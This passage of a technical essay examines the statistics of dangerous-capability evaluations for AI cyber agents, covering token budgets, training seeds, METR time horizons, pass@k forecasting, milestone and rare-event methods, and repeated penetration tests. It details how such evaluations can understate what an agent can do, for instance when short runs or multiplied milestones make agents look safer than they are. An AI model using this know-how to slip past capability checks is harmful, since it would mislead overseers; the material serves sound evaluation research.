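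Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing two models that seems unsafe here. They call performance different if the models' 95% intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old agent succeeds in 100 of 500 runs (an interval of 17% to 24%) and a new one in 3 of 10 (11% to 61%). Under the rule, they would count as equivalent, although the new agent's success rate could be more than twice as high. Running the new agent fewer times would tend to widen its interval and make equivalence easier to claim.

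*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. For two agents with equal standard errors, this is like testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level, so it misses many real differences. The paper also suggests adding runs until each interval reaches a width that the evaluator chose in advance. This puts the runs where they reduce uncertainty most, since a task that the agent solves half the time needs far more runs than one it nearly always fails. But if even a 2% success rate would be dangerous, the evaluator needs much narrower intervals for the tasks that the agent seems unable to do.

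### Longer runs move the estimate

More tasks and more runs narrow the interval around the agent's success rate at a given token budget, but they don't correct the underestimate that results when that budget is too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. The newest models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

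AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In its illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. In the 40-task example, doubling the number of runs from five to ten reduces the standard error by only 0.2 points.

Here is what those illustrative rates would mean for an evaluator with 500 million tokens to spend on one task, if every run used its full budget:

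| | 250 runs of 2 million tokens | 10 runs of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 30% |
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 14.5 points |
| Expected successes | 12.5 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one success | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| Tokens per success | 40 million | 167 million |

The ten long runs are better for estimating what the agent can do with 50 million tokens, despite their large standard error, because the short runs would give a precise estimate that is 25 points too low. But the short runs produce four times as many successes for the same money. An attacker who can retry freely would prefer them, and an evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent can do the task at all might too.

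But if a task can't be done in 2 million tokens, no number of runs that short would produce a success. Evaluators seldom know in advance which tasks these are, so it seems sensible to start with a few long runs.

If the harness records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, the evaluator can also use long runs to calculate the success rate at every smaller budget. (This works less well if the agent knows its budget and paces itself.) AISI plots its results this way, with success rate against token budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the measured rate is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens. If it has flattened, the evaluator can use a smaller budget for each run and include more tasks. Some agents do reach a plateau, as in the joint exercise, where doubling the limit made almost no difference for one model.

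AISI says its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Based on METR's results, the same gains may not appear on all software engineering tasks.

These tasks were affordable to run. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so ten runs on each of 40 tasks would cost about $4,000. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 per run. But if success rises with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling of the budget adds only as much as the previous doubling did.

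Irregular suggests choosing the budget for each run by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If the budget is very small, successes are rare and each is expensive. If it is very large, much of the money goes to runs that can no longer succeed. Cost per success is lowest in between, and on AISI's and Irregular's harder challenges it did fall and then rise as the budget grew. The lowest point helps in judging whether an attack would be worth the money, but it is less useful for finding the limit of an agent's ability, since a well-funded attacker may pay more per success for a valuable target. The estimate is also very noisy when there are few successes. With 3 successes in 10 runs at $10 each, the cost per success is $33, but the exact interval for the success rate gives a range of $15 to about $150.

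### Too few long tasks

METR's time horizon estimates show that measurements of a capable agent can be imprecise when a suite has few hard tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long.

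To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on all the tasks:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gets the interval by resampling its data many times and refitting the curve each time. It first resamples the families of tasks, then the tasks in each family, then the attempts at each task.

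More runs per task would barely narrow this interval. With GPT-5's mixture of outcomes, the average success rate on five tasks with six runs each has a standard error of 19 percentage points. Increasing to 60 runs per task would reduce it only to 18. Using 20 tasks with six runs each would reduce it to 9.5, with 120 runs in total instead of 300.

Because the curve is shallow, an error in the success rate produces a much larger error in hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. With a curve this shallow, a 10-point error in the success rate near the horizon changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

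A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 happens to be strong in this field and scored 100% on three of the tasks, where its predecessor had scored between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the successes are genuine.

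Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which made it cross 50% later. A few such failures would have mattered much less with plenty of tasks on both sides of the horizon.

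No task in that suite lasts more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview is longer than any task METR had tested. Estimating an upper limit requires tasks that the agent fails, and the suite had few of those.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than they appear from the separate intervals. METR resamples the tasks independently for each model, although the models attempt the same tasks. Using the same resampled tasks for both models would cancel some of the shared variation, as in Miller's paired test, and would probably narrow the interval for the ratio of their horizons.

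METR has been adding longer tasks. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which noticeably narrowed the intervals for recent models (METR, 2026). In November, it published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

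The lengths of these new tasks are estimates, which adds another source of error. METR's March note found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled as 40 hours might take 10. The lengths of the longest tasks in a suite are especially likely to be overestimated, because some tasks rank as the longest only because of an error in their estimate. METR's rough correction for this would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

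## Does a result hold for another training run or checkpoint?

More tasks, more evaluation runs and longer evaluation runs all test the same trained model. That is enough if the claim is about one released set of weights. For example, "This model can finish The Last Ones" is a claim about the weights users will receive, and training the model again would give no evidence about those weights.

Other claims are about a training method, for example that fine-tuning on exploit write-ups gives an open-weight model dangerous cyber skills, or that another method removes them. Anyone who repeats the training will get different weights, so the evidence has to come from more than one trained model.

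Claims about trends also need several models. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The error bands for individual models come from resampling tasks and runs, so they don't include the variation in capability between models trained with the same recipe. That variation adds scatter around the trend line, and only including more models can average it out.

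### What a seed changes

In pretraining, the seed determines the model's initial weights and usually the order of the training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, has more sources of randomness. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) lists the initial weights, random events in the environment, the agent's choice of actions and the choice of data for each update.

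The agent's choices produce the data it learns from. A model that happens to solve a hard task early gets a reward and can build on it, while a copy that misses the solution may learn something else. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025), models seldom found the right answer on hard tasks and instead learned to collect the smaller rewards for correct formatting, so the researchers trained only on easy tasks. Luck probably matters most when successes are this rare, though the study did not compare seeds.

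Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) trains language-model agents with reinforcement learning and does not claim that training is exactly repeatable, because the hardware and the environments run many operations in parallel. Each of its main results comes from a single training run with seed 0.

A frontier model is in practice a sample of one training run, because training it again would cost too much. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites cost as the reason for using single runs even for models with 1.6 billion parameters. A developer could more easily repeat only the later stages of training from the same pretrained model, but that would not capture variation from pretraining.

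Researchers also use "seed" for the random numbers in a test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 evaluation seeds, with each model's weights unchanged. Such figures measure variation between repeated runs of the same test on the same model.

### How far apart do retrained models land?

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into this problem first. As Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that random variation made reported improvements hard to interpret. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explained how the number of seeds determines the chance of a wrong conclusion. Dodge and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and found that the results differed substantially. For language-model benchmarks,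 *A Sober Look* cites Madaan and colleagues (2024) among those calling for error bars and multiple runs.

In pretraining, averages over many benchmarks can be very stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times and got average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training with some outlier runs. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed.

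A technique can also appear to work with some seeds and not others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* first trained its model on artificial strings of nested brackets, which raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points on all three seeds. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tried a similar technique on smaller models in several languages, and in most set-ups the benefit was inconsistent across three identical runs.

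How much scores vary between training runs after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning depends heavily on the method and the task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code on three seeds each, and the standard deviation was about half a point or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. In *SD-Search* (2026), a small search agent's average score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which coding agents try to improve a small language model, reports a spread of mostly 1 to 3 points over three seeds, but up to 6.9 on code. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compared three methods on a tool-use task. One method's scores ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% over three seeds, while the other two methods' scores stayed within 1.6 points.

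Results can vary between training runs even with a larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed. All three copies reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A harness that requires that line would score those responses as failures, even if the model had solved the problem. When one retrained copy does much worse than another, an evaluator should check the transcripts before concluding that it is less capable.

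None of these studies measured how a frontier model's cyber skills vary between seeds. Most of the small spreads are for averages over many questions, and a dangerous-capability evaluation with a few hard tasks would probably show a larger spread.

### Retraining a network defender

The best evidence from a security task comes from CAGE Challenge 4, where a team of agents defends a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. The team loses points when users cannot work or reach services, so scores closer to zero are better. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports tests of KEEP, a defender whose creators released its weights. Over four evaluations of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191, with a 95% interval of −203 to −180.

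Rice and colleagues then trained KEEP from scratch on three seeds, chosen by a rule that did not depend on their final performance. The three copies' average scores were −317, −219 and −190. The gap between the best and worst was 127 points, about twice the gap between KEEP and its main rival, H-MARL Expert. The interval for the released copy was only 23 points wide because it covers repeated tests of one set of weights.

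Part of the spread may come from how quickly each copy learned, since two were still improving when training stopped. Rice and colleagues also fixed faults in the released training software, so this was not an exact repeat. The public code does not show how long the original trained or how its creators chose it. If they trained several copies and released the best, new copies would usually do worse than the original, as two of the three did.

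Further training gave mixed results too. Rice and colleagues continued training the released weights against a tougher attacker on three seeds and evaluated each copy three times. One copy gained an average of 70 points, while the others lost 52 and 124. All three evaluations of each copy agreed on the direction, so the split between copies was not noise in the test. Against an even tougher attacker, all three copies improved on average. A fine-tuning attack also starts from released weights and trains them further, so two teams that each try the same attack once could reach opposite conclusions.

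The network that chooses KEEP's actions has fewer than half a million parameters, so these differences may not be the same size in language models.

### What do cyber researchers report?

Most papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security would miss variation between training runs. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 such papers, including work on penetration testing and network defence. They found no discussion of repeated training or variance in 38 papers, partial treatment in 6, and adequate treatment in 22. They recommend training at least 5 copies of an agent, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

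McFadden and colleagues tested two versions of an agent that looks for ways to inject code into web pages, running each version 20 times. The original found 75% of the vulnerabilities on average (95% interval 59% to 91%), and a modified version found 85% (77% to 94%). The interval for the original implies a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points between runs. They call the improvement significant, but if the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time.

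Muzsai and colleagues trained three language models for offence: one without hints, one with hints, and one with hints only at first. They concluded that leaving hints out is better because that model solved tasks more consistently. They describe only one training experiment for each approach, so the difference could come from the random seed rather than the hints.

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Pentest-R1* that their trained model solved 15% of Cybench, or six of the 40 tasks, which tied it with the best commercial models they compared. If a run with a different seed solved one task more or one fewer, the ranking would change.

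Larger gains are less likely to be due to chance. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) raised a model's success rate on tasks with hidden flags from 11.6% to 43.6%. The 43.6% figure has a standard error of about 3.3 points if its 225 results are independent. That error does not include variation between training runs, but the 32-point gain is more than twice the widest gap between seeds in the tool-use study, so its direction is much more certain than its exact size.

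### The arithmetic of few seeds

For n trained copies whose scores have an observed standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average score is the observed average plus or minus

t × s / √n

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from the same few copies. The table assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds.

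| Trained copies | Half-width of the interval, in observed standard deviations | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The three retrained copies of KEEP average −242, with a standard deviation of 66. The interval's half-width is 2.48 × 66, or about 165 points, so it runs from −407 to −77. It includes scores much worse than the released copy's and much better than H-MARL Expert's.

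Comparing two training methods takes many seeds if the true difference is small. The formula that Bjarnason and colleagues used for passes through a benchmark also works for seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 16 seeds per method. A 3-point difference takes about 44, and a 2-point difference about 98. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accepts a single seed for quantities such as speed, where repeated measurements of one model bound the error, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

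Training both methods on the same seeds can help when comparing them, because each pair of runs starts from the same weights. Rice and colleagues did this with two versions of KEEP, one of which skipped any defender that was still carrying out its last action. At 400 training updates, that version led by 82, 251, 206 and 460 points on the four seeds. Each lead was statistically clear over the 100 test episodes. But the interval for the average lead runs from −0.4 to 500 points, because a claim about the method has only four results to support it, one per seed.

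Choosing the best seed makes a method look better than it is. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three scores averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. For KEEP, choosing the best of three would add about 56 points.

For a fine-tuning attack, though, the most capable copy may be the one that matters, because an attacker can train several and keep the best. If one seed in ten produces a dangerous model, an evaluator who trains three copies has a 73% chance of missing it. The evaluator would need 29 copies to bring that chance below 5%, just as it takes 29 runs to have less than a 5% chance of seeing only failures when the success rate is 10%.

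### Why more runs cannot replace more seeds

Suppose an evaluator trains k copies of a model and runs each of them r times on a task. Let S be the variance of the copies' true success rates and V the average variance of a single run of one copy. Then

variance of the average = (S + V/r) / k

This is the same formula as for tasks and runs, with copies in place of tasks, so adding runs reduces only the V/r term. For a claim about one released copy, the S term drops out.

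Suppose a recipe produces models that finish a cyber range 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. Then S is 0.01 and V is 0.20.

| Trained copies | Runs of each | Standard error for a claim about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 points |

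Running each of ten copies ten times gives a far better estimate than running one copy 10,000 times. An evaluator with only one copy would not notice how imprecise their estimate is, because S cannot be estimated from a single copy. After 10,000 runs, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, a twentieth of the correct figure.

Fine-tuning a copy costs much more than running it once, so it makes sense to run each copy many times. If fine-tuning one copy costs as much as 1,000 runs, the cost formula for tasks gives an optimum of about 141 runs per copy.

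More seeds do not make up for too few tasks, since every trained model attempts the same ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used up to eight seeds for each combination of starting checkpoint and reward, and tested all the models for a given kind of task on the same 200 problems. Comparing the seeds shows how much results vary between training runs, but not how they would change with other problems.

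### Interquartile means and the bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that comparisons based on a few training runs were unreliable. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, interval estimates and outlier-resistant averages became the recommended practice. One such average is the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of the scores pooled from all training runs and tasks.

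The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, is useful for comparing training methods because one unusual run cannot determine the result. But this average can also hide a dangerous capability. Suppose five separately trained copies of a model attempt four tasks. One copy succeeds 60% of the time on every task, and the others never succeed. The ordinary average is 12%, but the interquartile mean is zero because all four of the successful copy's scores are in the discarded top quarter.

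The stratified bootstrap gives an interval for such an average. For each task, the researcher draws with replacement as many scores as there are copies, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated averages form the interval.

Resampling trained copies separately for each task suits experiments in which researchers train a new agent for every game. A language model usually attempts all the tasks with the same weights, so a strong copy may do well on all of them. The evaluator should then resample whole copies, keeping each copy's scores together, because resampling separately for each task will make the confidence interval too narrow.

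The bootstrap also works badly with three copies. All three random draws are the lowest copy 1 time in 27 (3.7%), which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The same is true of the highest copy, so the interval for the ordinary average runs from the lowest copy to the highest. For KEEP, this interval is −317 to −190, much narrower than the t interval. If scores are symmetric around the true average, all three copies fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the bootstrap interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

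### Checkpoints as a cheaper substitute

Developers save many checkpoints during a training run, and testing several of them can show whether a score depends on exactly when training stopped. This takes much less compute than training again. For the 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across checkpoints, which was large enough to account for the differences between seeds.

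Checkpoints can also understate the variation between training runs, because they share the same initial weights and most of the same training. The weakest retrained copy of KEEP scored −336, −371, −360 and −324 at four checkpoints, a standard deviation of 22 points. The standard deviation across the three seeds was three times as large. If a model is still learning, checkpoints can instead overstate the variation, because the differences between them include real progress.

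Another compromise is to repeat only the last part of training. *Metadata Conditioning* started from a checkpoint 90% of the way through training and completed the rest three times with different data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although results on one set of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Because all three runs shared the first 90% of training, this variation is a lower bound on the variation between full training runs.

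Results from a checkpoint early in training may not even show which method will end up better. In the comparison of two versions of KEEP, the version that ended up worse was far ahead on all four seeds after 100 updates and behind on all four after 200.

### When does a changed model need a new evaluation?

Any further training produces a different model, even if its name stays the same. Testing only new releases would have missed the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview and its success on Cooling Tower. The safest evidence for a release decision comes from testing the exact weights the developer plans to release.

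Running a full evaluation after every small update would be expensive, so a short screening test seems sensible. It should include tasks that the old checkpoint solved only sometimes or never, since tasks it always solved cannot show an improvement. A genuine success on a dangerous task that the old checkpoint never solved would be a good reason to run the full evaluation. More training on programming or security tasks probably justifies a full evaluation whatever the screening test shows.

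A clean screening result is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced the model in their data-analysis agents with a larger one from the same family. The average score rose by less than the standard deviation between runs, and when one run of each model was compared, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. The gain also depended on the scaffold, and one agent improved more than twice as much as the others. On a cyber range, detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% with 80% power would take about 62 runs of each checkpoint.

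## What do a few test runs say about thousands of deployment runs?

An agent that succeeds in 2% of runs has an 82% chance of failing every run of a ten-run evaluation. In 1,000 independent attempts after release, the same agent would succeed about 20 times. That forecast assumes a 2% chance of success on every attempt, but in practice the chance differs between targets and can change from one attempt to the next.

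### Why the average is not enough

If an attacker spreads 1,000 attempts evenly over many targets, the expected number of successes depends only on the agent's average success probability. The number of different targets it breaks into also depends on how much the probability varies between targets. Suppose the agent attacks each target 20 times. If its success probability is 10% on every target, it breaks into 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of them. If the probability is 20% on half the targets and zero on the rest, the average is still 10%, but the agent breaks into only 49%.

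An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k for each target before averaging. The counting method works only when k is no larger than the number of runs per target, so predicting 1,000 attempts from ten runs requires a model of how the success probability p varies between targets.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the successes on each task are binomial. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely and then calculates

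pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. All the agents in this table succeed in 10% of single attempts:

| Success probabilities across targets | Targets broken in 20 attempts each | In 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every target | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 9 | 69% | 99% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.2, β = 1.8 | 42% | 73% |
| 20% on half, zero on the rest | 49% | 50% |

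The model can't represent the last row, because a beta distribution implies that the agent eventually succeeds on every target. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as that row would predict 66% after 20 attempts and 98% after 1,000. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) adds a separate factor for the largest share of tasks a model can ever solve. But ten runs per target provide little information about that factor. An agent with a 0.1% chance of success on a target fails all ten runs 99% of the time, so ten runs usually can't distinguish that target from an impossible one.

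Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions against 10,000 runs of every problem. With only 10,000 runs in total across all problems, their method was more accurate than the usual one, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. They also recommend giving more runs to the hardest problems. If the success probabilities were known, the best number of runs for a problem with success probability p would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹), where k is the number of attempts being predicted. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for predicting 1,000 attempts, the most runs would go to problems that the agent solves about once in 2,000 runs. The advantage of this allocation was hard to isolate on real datasets, but it was large in simulations with a few hard problems among many easy ones.

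### Multiplying milestones

Measuring a success probability of 0.1% directly takes about 1,000 runs for each success. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two cheaper methods in 2024. One splits the task into milestones M₁ to Mₙ and multiplies their success probabilities:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The evaluator estimates the probability of passing each milestone by starting the agent as if it had already passed the previous one. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each with probability 20%, and so completes the task in 0.16% of runs. With 100 runs for each milestone, the estimate of that completion rate has a standard error of about 40% of its value. The same precision would take about 3,900 complete runs.

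Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mostly calculations and puzzles in which each step uses the result of the last. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 100 times on each whole task and 100 times from each milestone. When a whole-task run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten measured success rates were inside the method's 97.5% interval. When any run with the right final answer counted, seven rates were above the interval, though two of those were less than two percentage points above it, which could be chance. On a task about volumes of freon, the milestone estimate was 56%, but the agent found the answer in 91% of runs. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, and the agent succeeded in 3 runs out of 100.

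The estimates were too low because the milestones describe only one route to the goal, and the agent sometimes took another, as attackers do. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra reached the internal systems without breaking into the machines at the edge of the network, so an estimate that multiplied in the probability of that break-in would have left out the route it took.

Success at different milestones can also depend on the same cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every step of an attack succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails if it doesn't. If the condition holds in 10% of attacks, two milestones tested separately each have a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but the true rate for the whole attack is 10%.

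### Measuring how much help the agent needs

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the agent can't get through the milestones alone. At each step the model writes N possible next moves, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number iⱼ at step j, the estimate for the whole task is the product, over all steps, of

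1 / (iⱼ(iⱼ + 1))

This halves the estimate at every step, even when the expert always picks the model's top move. A ten-step run that needed no correction would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the method underestimated the agent's success rate on all ten tasks. On a task that only required doubling a number repeatedly, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The estimates were too low even though the researchers had left failed guided runs out of the average, which should have raised them. A conversion table could not correct the estimates, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can lower its estimate to that of a hard task.

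Both methods therefore made agents look safer than they were, though the milestone method is still useful when the agent has to follow the prescribed route. Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for estimating rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, from other fields.

### How much progress does a failure erase?

Even a good estimate for one complete attempt doesn't settle the risk from many, because an attacker may keep part of the progress from a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Let p be the success probability at each of k milestones, and B the total number of tries at individual milestones. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is roughly

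B × pᵏ if each failure sends the agent back to the start

(B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

They apply exact versions of these formulas to results from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, ten failures per milestone imply that the chance of completion stays below 1% for up to 185 tries if every failure erases all progress, but for only 10 tries if progress is kept. The gap widens with more tries. To show that the risk stays below 0.01% over a million tries, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed runs in the first case and 16 million in the second.

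Real attacks are often closer to the second case, since a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left behind on a target.

The bounds also assume that the agent has no other route and never does better at a milestone than it did in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Testing from prepared starting points can't check this.

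### Extrapolating from the extremes

Another approach is to measure how close each test case came to a failure and extrapolate from the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each request they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled response was a refusal. The forecast has three steps:

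1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
3. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ to predict the score of the one-in-n request, then convert it back to a probability.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. If the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the one-in-1,000 request has 10⁻³, that factor is 0.6. The forecast is then 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.6%, for the one-in-10,000 request and about 8% for the one-in-100,000 request.

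Many requests can together make a harmful response likely, even if each one is very unlikely to produce it. If pᵢ is the chance that request i produces a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). For example, 100,000 requests that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance give a 63% chance overall.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. The researchers assumed that the test requests came from the same distribution as the later ones, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests.

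Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply to a toxic user prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They divide the error into random noise, curvature in the line beyond the data, and rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. Better statistics can't correct for the missing inputs. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

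Ten extreme scores are also too few to estimate curvature well. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of the usual shape parameter ξ as (1 + ξ)/√n for n extreme scores. A positive ξ means that very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and a negative ξ means that scores have a ceiling. If the true value is zero, ten scores leave a 95% margin of about 0.6 in either direction, so the data are consistent with either a positive or a negative ξ. The number of scores can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a related forecast on 7,725 queries, but these are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries.

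The method is also expensive for agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific answer in one pass through the model, but estimating an agent's success probability requires repeated runs. AISI's long runs cost $10 on average, so 100 runs against each of 1,000 targets would cost $1 million.

Evaluators can instead search for inputs that cause the behaviour and then correct for how rare those inputs are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a rare-event method to estimate the probability of extreme resource consumption in twelve models under a specified distribution of prompts. The estimate is only as realistic as that distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

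### What do repeated penetration tests add up to?

Penetration testers look for as many weaknesses as they can, so the combined findings of several runs matter more than those of an average run. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the penetration-testing company Ethiack, ran agents three times on each of three deliberately vulnerable web applications. Security researchers had listed 108 vulnerabilities across the three applications. Every run started from a clean installation, and the agents had no memory of earlier runs.

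No agent found all the listed vulnerabilities in one run. The scaffold Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly twice as many in three runs combined as in an average run. On the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange*, most agents gained about as much from three runs.

False reports also accumulate across runs. With the same model in the scaffold PentAGI, merging three runs added so many false findings that the combined score, which weights accuracy more heavily than coverage, fell below the average for single runs. This matters a good deal to a company that has to check every report, but an attacker can often discard a false lead by trying it, so the loss of accuracy is less of a barrier to misuse. Some "false" findings may also be real vulnerabilities missing from the list, so Conde and colleagues recommend that experts review unmatched reports and update the list.

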